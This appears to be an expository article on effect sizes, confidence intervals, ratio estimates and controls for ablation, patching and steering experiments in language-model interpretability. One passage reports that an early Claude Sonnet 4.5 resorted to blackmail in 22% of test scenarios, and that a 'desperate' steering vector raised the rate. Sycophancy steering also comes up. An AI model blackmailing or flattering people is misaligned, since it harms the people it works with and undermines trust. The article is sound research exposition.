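# Effect sizes and confidence intervals for intervention experiments on neural networks

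## What an intervention experiment measures

An intervention experiment on a neural network changes something inside the network while it processes an input, holds everything else fixed, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use such experiments mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its parts do. A typical result is a claim that some part of the network matters for some behaviour. An effect size measures how much that part matters, and a confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. Researchers seldom report any estimate of uncertainty with their findings, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025).

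Most of these experiments study language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. This score is called a logit. Between input and output, a stack of layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Activations change with the prompt, whereas the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

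A component is any piece of this computation whose output a researcher can read and replace. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the neuron as the smallest meaningful component. A neuron is a single number in a list of activations. An attention head is larger and carries information from one position in the text to another. The heads and the other blocks of a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum that each layer passes to the next.

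### Ways of intervening

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head affects whether a network correctly continues "The key" with "is" rather than "are". Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over many prompts. Resampling ablation sets it to the head's output on another prompt, chosen at random.

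These variants remove different things, and the choice between them can change the result, sometimes by a lot. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since a component's neutral state may not be zero. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt is an English sentence, a head's contribution to marking the text as English survives. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resampling ablation tries many replacement activations and averages their effects.

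Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Resampling ablation is the same operation, but here the second prompt is chosen to differ from the first only in the landmark.

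Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", they averaged the residual-stream activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. Adding one of these vectors while the model writes pushes the text towards that emotion. The same vector can have different effects on different prompts because the result depends on the activations already there, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

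### Outcomes and the per-prompt effect

To measure a change in the output, one first has to boil the output down to a number. The commonest choice is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where "Mary" is correct and "John" is wrong:

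$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$

The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is $e^{LD}$, so at a logit difference of 4.0 the model makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John", and at 2.9 about 18 times. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add their contributions to the logits more or less directly, and a component that favours names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. They also warn that the logit difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's doesn't rise.

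Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

For longer outputs there may be no single correct token, so researchers count how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic's shorter account of the steering work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in a set of test scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

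Whatever the outcome, the basic quantity is the per-prompt effect. For prompt $i$, with outcome $Y$,

$d_i = Y_i(\text{with the intervention}) - Y_i(\text{without it})$

An ablation that hurts performance thus has a negative effect. Other works subtract in the opposite order, and Mueller and colleagues use one order in their main formula and the other in the diagram beside it, so a reader needs to check the sign before comparing two sources. When an ablation lowers the logit difference, it is convenient to report the drop as a positive number, so a drop of 1.1 is an effect of −1.1.

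### What is exact and what varies

When the weights, the prompt and the intervention are all fixed, researchers can compute the per-prompt effect on a logit difference exactly by running the network with and without the intervention and subtracting. A medical trial has to infer the effect from groups, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Méloux and colleagues make the same point in the language of causal analysis, writing that simulating the network under both conditions gives the exact effect for a given input and a given corruption of it.

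The same is true of generated text as long as the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding in a steering experiment so that any difference between two outputs should come only from the steering strength.

Results can vary slightly between runs because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the order in which a graphics processor adds them can alter the last digits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test with greedy decoding in which one prompt's output changed from the 58th token onward when the prompt was processed in a batch with seven copies of itself instead of alone, though three larger batches showed no difference. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size and found that it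 nearly vanishes with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In one of the paper's 16-bit cases, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, a shift of about 0.12 in their logit difference. A shift of that size hardly matters for an effect of one logit, but it would matter a good deal for an effect of a tenth of a logit. The remedy is higher precision, and no statistical method is needed.

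Statistics enters when one averages, and there are three things to average over.

The first is prompts. A researcher usually wants to make a claim about a kind of sentence, not just one sentence about John and Mary, and the prompts tested are a sample of that kind. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the spread across prompts was often about half the size of the average effect.

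Sampled outputs matter when the model picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. A single response to a blackmail scenario is then a yes or a no, and only repeated sampling reveals the underlying rate, even for one prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this source of noise from the choice of questions. If $A$ is the score on question $x$ with random draw $\varepsilon$, then

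$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}_x[\,E_\varepsilon(A)\,] + E_x[\,\text{Var}_\varepsilon(A)\,]$

The left-hand term is the total variance (the square of the standard deviation, defined below). It equals the variance of the questions' average scores plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second part of this sum.

Training a network starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the training seed. A different seed produces a different network, which may perform just as well but work differently inside. To support a claim about what networks of a certain design learn, an experiment must therefore average over seeds, however many prompts it uses. This isn't necessary for a claim about one downloadable model.

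### Mean, standard error and confidence interval

Given per-prompt effects $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the mean is $\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum d_i$. The standard deviation measures how far single prompts typically lie from that mean:

$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum (d_i - \bar d)^2}$

(Wang divides by $n$ instead, which at 100 prompts makes the result half a percent smaller.) The standard error measures something else, namely how far the mean itself would typically move if one drew a fresh set of $n$ prompts:

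$SE = s/\sqrt{n}$

Adding prompts shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, since prompts still differ from one another. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error. This assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which may not be true of prompts built from one template.

With a large sample, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from $\bar d - 1.96\,SE$ to $\bar d + 1.96\,SE$. The 95% means that if we repeated the experiment many times with new prompts from the same source, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true mean over all prompts from that source.

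People often read too much into a 95% confidence interval. It is usually far narrower than the range that contains 95% of the per-prompt effects. If a second experiment of equal size is run, its mean has about an 83% chance of landing inside the first experiment's interval, rather than 95%, because the second mean has its own error. Strictly, the true value is a fixed number that is either inside a particular interval or not, so it does not have a 95% probability of being inside. The interval also reflects only the kind of repetition used to compute the standard error, so an interval computed from prompts in one network does not show how much the effect varies between networks.

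### An invented example

The following data are invented, and later calculations reuse them. A team trains three networks of the same design from different seeds, then ablates one attention head in each while running the same 100 prompts. The prompts could be sentences like the one about John and Mary.

The team first has to match the head in the first network to one in each of the other two, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. One way, used by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, is to record how strongly each head links every pair of positions in a prompt, compare these patterns between networks over 100 prompts, and take the most similar head in the same layer. That head can still be a poor match. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. In the invented example, each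 network has a head that matches well.

| Invented data | Mean logit difference, no ablation | Mean logit difference, head ablated | Mean drop | Standard deviation of per-prompt drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Network B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Network C | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The logit difference itself has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, both with and without the ablation. The drops vary less because each one compares a prompt with itself. A prompt that is easy for the intact network tends to stay easy after the ablation, so the subtraction removes most of the variation in difficulty between prompts.

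In network A, the standard error over prompts is $1.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.12$, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean drop is 0.46 to 0.94. The drops on individual prompts vary much more widely. If they are normally distributed, the ablation raises the logit difference on more than a quarter of the prompts. In network C, the same calculation gives an interval of 1.36 to 1.84, entirely above the one for network A, even though both experiments use the same design, prompts and matching procedure.

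A drop of 1.1 logits is a little over a quarter of the original 4.0. The drop can also be divided by a standard deviation to get a standardised effect size, which is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 2.0 and about 0.92 with one of 1.2. It is also unclear how certain the effect is, because the team has 300 per-prompt drops but only three networks.

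## Raw effects and fractions of behaviour restored or removed

The raw effect is the simplest measure of effect size. It is the average of the per-prompt effects, in their original units. In the invented example, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1.1 logits on average. When researchers count how often a behaviour occurs, the unit is the percentage point. If steering lowers the rate of a behaviour from 20% of responses to 15%, the raw effect is −5 percentage points.

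A raw effect requires few assumptions, but it is hard to judge without the starting value. A loss of 1.1 logits is modest if the network starts at 4.0, but it eliminates the preference if the network starts at 1.1. Interpretability researchers therefore often divide the effect by the size of the behaviour and report a fraction.

### Dividing by the model's own behaviour

Patching usually copies an activation from a clean run, in which the model shows the behaviour, into a run on a corrupted prompt, which differs in some key detail. If the second run is labelled "corrupted" without the patch and "patched" with it, the fraction of the behaviour that the patch restores is

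$\dfrac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the patch restores 25% of the logit difference lost to corruption. Zhang and Nanda always normalise logit differences this way, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the practice as standard.

An ablation starts from the clean run, so its effect is naturally expressed as the fraction of the behaviour removed. In the invented example this is (4.0 − 2.9)/4.0, or 27.5%. The same calculation works for other outcomes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, divides the change in the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer by the original gap, so 1.0 means the patch removes the preference completely.

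Both fractions are standardised effects, since the logits cancel and leave a number without units. They divide by the model's own behaviour, whereas Cohen's d divides by a standard deviation. Variation between prompts therefore does not affect the fraction, which would still be 27.5% if the drops varied twice as much.

The result depends on what counts as zero behaviour. Dividing by 4.0 treats the behaviour as absent when the logit difference is 0, where the model gives "Mary" and "John" equal probability. Suppose the team instead measured from a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the book, so that "John" is the right answer. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, might then be about −4.0. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs would be 8.0, and the same drop of 1.1 would be just under 14% of it. Either choice is defensible, but a reader can't compare the two percentages without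 knowing the gap used for each.

The fraction can be above 1 or below 0, so it isn't a share of a fixed whole. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the gain from each intervention by the gain from a much larger patch, and notes that values can exceed 1 because the larger patch is a reference, not an upper limit. Negative values mean that the model moved towards the wrong answer. The fractions for separate components also don't have to add up to 1, because other heads compensate for part of the loss after some ablations. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so the measured effect of the ablation was only 30% of what the component had contributed.

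### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

A researcher has to choose an outcome before computing a fraction, and the same intervention can look large on one outcome and negligible on another. The table below applies a drop of 1.1 logits to three invented prompts, assuming for simplicity that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens.

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Fall in probability | Top answer |
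|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 2.9 | 98.2% to 94.8% | 3.4 points | stays "Mary" |
| 1.0 to −0.1 | 73.1% to 47.5% | 25.6 points | changes to "John" |
| −4.0 to −5.1 | 1.8% to 0.6% | 1.2 points | stays "John" |

Probabilities saturate, or flatten out, near 0% and 100%. The log probability of the correct answer saturates only near 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda show this in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", where the log probability of the correct answer levels off after layer 17 even though the model's confidence can still grow a good deal.

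Saturation near zero can hide a component. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that work against the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and flagged any whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so it was not flagged. Both heads were flagged when the outcome was the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts more heavily, by putting in three unrelated names, the probability of the original name fell to 0.0005. Neither head was then detected using probability, but both were still detected using the logit difference.

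Measuring in probability can also exaggerate the difference between two effects. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of patching at the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured in logit difference. A claim that the model looks up the fact at the last token would seem far stronger if only the probability result were reported.

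Ablation changes accuracy only on prompts where it changes the top answer. If the logit differences in the invented example are normally distributed, the intact networks give "Mary" the higher logit on 97.7% of prompts and the ablated ones on 92.6%. Ablating the head thus removes 27.5% of the logit difference but lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If many components each contribute a little, measuring accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the model over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for finding components, but accept accuracy for confirming a finished explanation, since people often care about whether the model gets the answer right.

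Probability is useful when a task has a whole set of right answers, such as every year later than 1732, because their probabilities are easy to add up. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference in probability between right and wrong answers beside the logit difference, partly because the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1. Once the model has run, a second outcome takes almost no extra computation, and when the two disagree, the reason is usually worth knowing.

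### The mean of ratios and the ratio of means

With more than one prompt, there are two ways to get an average fraction, and they can give wildly different answers. Take two invented prompts:

| | Clean logit difference | Drop | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

The mean of the ratios is 1.63, which suggests that the ablation removes the behaviour and then reverses it. The ratio of the means is 0.65/2.05, or 0.32. The two differ so much because the model had almost no preference on prompt 2 before the ablation. Its clean logit difference was 0.1, so a small drop is three times the original value. If that difference had been −0.1, the prompt's ratio would have been −3 and the mean of the ratios −1.38, while the ratio of the means would have moved only from 0.32 to 0.33.

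The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by its clean logit difference. Prompt 1 gets about 98% of the weight here and prompt 2 about 2%.

A set of 100 normally distributed logit differences with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, as in the main example, has about a 40% chance of including at least one within 0.1 of zero. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because it brings in more near-zero divisors. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) point out in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that the true mean of the ratios does not exist when both quantities are normally distributed, so the average does not converge as the sample grows. In simulations by Franz (2007) in *Ratios*, intervals built from per-item ratios became less accurate as the sample grew from 20 pairs to 500.

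This problem appears in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, which re-examines a published circuit for the sentences about John and Mary. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The original researchers used the ratio of the means and found that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

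Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small divisors, which in one task left 229 pairs out of 256. The result then describes only prompts on which the model clearly shows the behaviour.
- *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) keeps every value and checks that no divisor is below one millionth. This rules out numerical failure, but a divisor of 0.001 would pass and still multiply the effect by a thousand.
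- *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) replaces the percentage in its main figures with the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. That avoids division, at the price of a threshold.

For most purposes the ratio of the means is the better choice. Franz says that averaging per-item ratios can be right if the divisors stay well away from zero and the numerator varies more where the divisor is larger. This would suit a component that removes roughly the same fraction of the behaviour on every prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that language model components seldom work this way and tend to shift the logit difference by an absolute amount instead. If they are right, even the ratio of the means depends partly on the prompt set. For example, removing a head that contributes 1.1 logits on every prompt removes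 27.5% of the behaviour where the clean average is 4.0 and 55% where it is 2.0. This is a good reason to report the raw effect and the clean average alongside any percentage.

### An interval for a ratio

The clean average is an estimate too, so an interval for the fraction has to allow for error in both numerator and divisor. Fieller's method does this by testing every candidate value of the ratio. If the true fraction removed is $r$, then the drop minus $r$ times the clean logit difference averages zero over all prompts. One computes this quantity for each prompt, takes its mean and standard error, and keeps $r$ if zero lies within the usual 95% interval. In symbols, with $\bar D$ the mean drop and $\bar C$ the mean clean logit difference, the method keeps every $r$ for which

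$(\bar D - r\bar C)^2 \le t^2\,(v_D - 2r\,v_{DC} + r^2 v_C)$

Here $v_D$ and $v_C$ are the squared standard errors of the two means, $v_{DC}$ is the covariance of the two means, and $t$ is about 1.96 for a large sample. The limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation.

In network A of the invented example, the mean drop is 0.7 and the clean average is 4.0, so the fraction removed is 17.5%. The standard errors are 0.12 and 0.20, and the standard deviations already given imply a correlation of 0.30 between a prompt's drop and its clean value. Fieller's interval for the fraction runs from 11.9% to 23.1%. Dividing the interval for the drop by 4.0, which treats the clean average as exact, gives 11.6% to 23.4%. The two intervals nearly agree because the clean average is twenty standard errors from zero.

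Suppose the team had picked harder prompts, with a clean average of only 0.3 and everything else unchanged. The estimated ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, but the interval for the clean average runs from −0.09 to 0.69 and includes zero. Fieller's method then excludes only the ratios between −6.7 and 1.0. It keeps everything else because the true clean average could be slightly above or slightly below zero, so the ratio could be enormous in either direction. If the drop had also been only 0.1, the method would have excluded nothing. In general, the interval is bounded exactly when the divisor differs significantly from zero. The raw effect doesn't have this problem, and the interval for the drop of 0.7 is still 0.46 to 0.94.

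A bootstrap is often easier to program. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, keeping each prompt's drop and clean value together, and computes the ratio of the means. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Resampling only the drops would treat the mean clean value as exact, and resampling the drops and clean values separately would lose the correlation between them.

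The weakness of this ordinary bootstrap is that it always produces finite limits. Franz cites proofs that any method unable to give an unbounded interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions. He recalculated one published data set in which the divisor was only just significant. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods Franz applied gave upper limits below 10. He considers the ordinary bootstrap safe when the standard error of the divisor is less than a third of its mean. Otherwise he recommends Fieller's method or a bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

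Readers can still roughly estimate the drop as a fraction of the clean average when a paper gives only a separate 95% interval for each. Von Luxburg and Franz show that dividing values in the drop's interval by values in the clean average's, and taking the smallest and largest results, gives a range with at least 90% coverage. For network A, this range is 10.6% to 25.9%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the divisor's interval excludes zero, and otherwise states that the reference is unusable. This rule helps avoid dramatic percentages computed from a behaviour that hardly occurs. However, Franz notes that if researchers report only the bounded intervals, the coverage of those intervals can be well below 95%. The problem is small when the divisor is many standard errors from zero, but serious when its interval barely excludes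 zero.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Per-prompt ratios also raise a question about circuits. If a circuit scores well on average but terribly on some prompts, is the circuit at fault or the score? Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that it is mostly the score. (They also study how the circuits themselves change when the prompts are resampled or rephrased.)

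They define the full model's behaviour $Q$ as the change in an outcome between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They then hold everything outside the circuit at its corrupted value, measure the behaviour that remains, $Q'$, and define unfaithfulness as

$U = |1 - Q'/Q| = |Q - Q'|\,/\,|Q|$

A perfect circuit scores 0. One test looked at whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to plural subjects. Most prompts scored low, but one reached 20, even though the researchers had found a separate circuit for each prompt. That prompt's score was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 with a larger one.

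Arithmetic supports part of their argument. The outcome in this test is a difference between two probabilities, so the gap $|Q - Q'|$ cannot exceed 2. A score of 80 is therefore possible only if the divisor, the full model's behaviour on that prompt, is 0.025 or less. But a small divisor doesn't prove that the circuit is sound. If the behaviour is 0.001, a score of 80 means a gap of only 0.08, but if it is 0.01, the gap is 0.8, which would be a drastic failure.

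Wu and colleagues report that high scores go with small values of $|Q|$. This is weak evidence by itself, since dividing by $|Q|$ tends to produce this pattern whatever the circuit does. Their better evidence is that the undivided gap tends to grow with $|Q|$, so prompts with weak behaviour usually have small gaps. But many of the correlations are not statistically significant, which they attribute to templates where nearly every prompt already scores well. In a task about choosing a later year, the gap first rises with $|Q|$ and then falls, so they removed the points above the first 70% of each template's range. This keeps the weak-behaviour prompts, which their claim concerns, but makes the overall trend look tidier than it does in the full data.

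In Wu and colleagues' explanation, importance is spread more evenly over the model's connections on prompts with weak behaviour, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. The circuit therefore does explain a smaller fraction of what the model does on those prompts, and the difference is not just arithmetic. This matters little for a claim about the total behaviour over many prompts, for which they recommend the ratio of the means, but it matters more for a claim that the circuit explains each case.

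The scores in the tens of thousands of percent are probably artefacts of dividing by numbers close to zero, but a good deal of the remaining variation between prompts is likely to be real. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, a range that a few extreme values would hardly affect.

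## Controls that give an effect a reference point

In the invented example, ablating the head lowers the networks' logit difference by 1.1 logits on average, or 27.5%. To judge whether that is a large effect, the team can compare it with a matched control, which is an intervention of the same kind and size on a random or irrelevant target. A drop of 1.1 would be unusually large if ablating an arbitrary head lowered the difference by 0.05, but not if it lowered it by 1.0.

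Some controls rule out much more than others. The weakest show only that not every intervention disrupts the model, while the strictest rule out nearly every explanation for the effect except the content that the component or vector supposedly carries.

### Random components

The usual control for an ablation is to ablate the same number of components, drawn at random from the same layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so most of the effect is specific to the selected heads.

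*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used random units as a control. For each grammatical rule, the study identified the most relevant 1% of units using 500 sentence pairs, set those units to their average, and measured performance on 500 new pairs. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, but it also fell by 5.82% when an equal number of random units were set to their average. Nearly three quarters of the drop therefore came from disturbing that many units, regardless of which ones.

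Random components are often a weak baseline. If a random neuron barely activates on a prompt, setting it to zero changes very little. A component found by searching also has an advantage over one drawn at random, which needs a separate correction.

### Random directions

Steering needs a different control, because a long enough vector can disrupt a model whatever its direction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied contrastive activation addition. This method takes pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a behaviour and one not, and averages the difference in activations over many pairs to get a steering vector for that behaviour. Raj built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

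The outcome was the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, out of the two on offer. Raj chose a layer and strength using one set of questions, froze the choice, and measured the effect on new questions. Across 109 such settings, steering moved the probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), or about 12 percentage points. For each setting, Raj also tried 20 control directions of each of three kinds:

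- A norm-matched direction is a random vector scaled to the same length as the real one.
- A label-shuffled direction comes from the same answer pairs and the same calculation, except that a coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour.
- An off-target-matched direction is a random vector scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does. Raj measured the disturbance as KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and accepted a match within 10%.

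All three controls had average gains below 0.005, but single control directions can be much stronger than the average. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of each control's directions in 105 of the 109 settings for the norm-matched control, 92 for the off-target-matched control, and only 79 for the label-shuffled control.

Label-shuffled directions are hard for a real vector to outperform because some of them point in a similar direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) rebuilt 320 of them for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They measured each one's cosine with the real vector, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5. Others pointed the opposite way, so positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.

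Shuffling makes the pair differences partly cancel, which leaves a short vector, and rescaling it to full length magnifies whatever remains of the real direction. Adding more answer pairs doesn't reliably fix this, because the number of pairs drops out of Luo and colleagues' approximation. Only four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. A vector that fails to beat this control may therefore still work.

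Off-target matching deals with another problem, which is that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small push of strength $c$ along a vector $v$, the disturbance is approximately

$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output probabilities react to a push in each direction. Matching the length of $v$ leaves $v^\top F v$ free, so a random vector of the right length may hardly affect the output at all. Such a vector is too weak to be a fair control.

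Luo and colleagues found that random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average (1.12 of 4.23 logits), even after matching the disturbance. Raj's equivalent control had an average effect close to zero. This may be because Raj pooled settings meant to strengthen a behaviour with settings meant to weaken it, so a disturbance that always shifts the answer the same way would count as a gain in some and a loss in others. Luo and colleagues measured a single vector pushing one way, so a general shift would not cancel out.

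Two of their other results help explain what it means when a vector has a larger effect than random directions. Adding the exact reverse of the real vector changed the score by −3.90 logits, so the effect depends on direction and isn't just general disruption. But directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, so outperforming random directions doesn't show that the vector is the only direction for the behaviour.

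### Values taken from other inputs

A component can pass the random control and still carry no information about the particular question in the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example in response to an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

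Yavuz's first experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. The outcome was the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by their effect under zero ablation and then replaced their activations in several ways.

| Neurons | Replacement value | Fraction of the margin removed (95% interval) |
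|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | 0.27 (0.26 to 0.30) |
| 12 random | Zero | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| 12 selected | Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| 12 selected | Value from a question with the other correct letter | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| 12 selected | Average over other questions | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) |

Giving the model these neurons' values from a question about a different city made almost no difference, although the first two rows alone suggest that the neurons are part of how the model arrives at the answer Paris. The neurons also passed other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost perfectly to the effect of the group, and on ten new questions the same group still removed 0.24 of the margin (0.22 to 0.26), compared with −0.01 for random neurons.

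This happens because the neurons' activations are nearly the same on every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there is no evidence that this signal carries any information about Paris. Bootstrap intervals from as few as ten questions tend to be somewhat too narrow, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.00 is far too large for that to matter.

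The same control gave a different result in Yavuz's second experiment, which used riddles with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models with 10 or 11 riddles each, the patched model preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

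This time, values from an unrelated riddle did have an effect, removing a median of 0.85 to 0.92 of the margin, depending on the model, compared with 1.52 to 1.89 for the matching patch. This suggests roughly half of the matching patch's effect came from disrupting the original answer and did not require information about Simba. The estimate is rough, since one model's interval ran from 0.02 to 1.40. Yavuz also drew only one random group per question, so the results provide little evidence of how much random groups differ.

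### How the effect depends on the type of ablation

Yavuz's first result is an extreme case of a general pattern. A component's activation on prompt $x$ is the sum of its average and a part specific to the prompt:

$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$

Zero ablation removes both a neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and its input-dependent deviation $\delta(x)$, whereas mean and resampling ablation change only $\delta(x)$. In Yavuz's neurons, $\mu$ was large and $\delta(x)$ was tiny, so only zero ablation had much effect.

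Zero and mean ablation should agree when the average activation is close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* confirms this. In five model families with averages near zero, the performance drops from the two ablations had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The two methods also roughly agreed for the GSM8K heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, with drops of 40.6% and 36.3%.

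An ablation deletes information, but the replacement value can also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A value copied from another prompt may lead later layers to process the text as if it were that prompt, and zero may be a value those layers never received in training. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

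They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They measured the effect as the change in loss, a measure of how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, zero ablation had about nine times the effect of their optimal constant, resampling nearly six times and mean ablation three times. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a smaller effect than the optimal constant, so its effect is best read as a lower bound on a component's contribution.

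The right ablation depends on the claim. Zero ablation is enough to show that the network needs a component's output to work normally. To show that the component carries particular information, such as which city the question is about, a researcher has to change only that information, using the component's values from other inputs.

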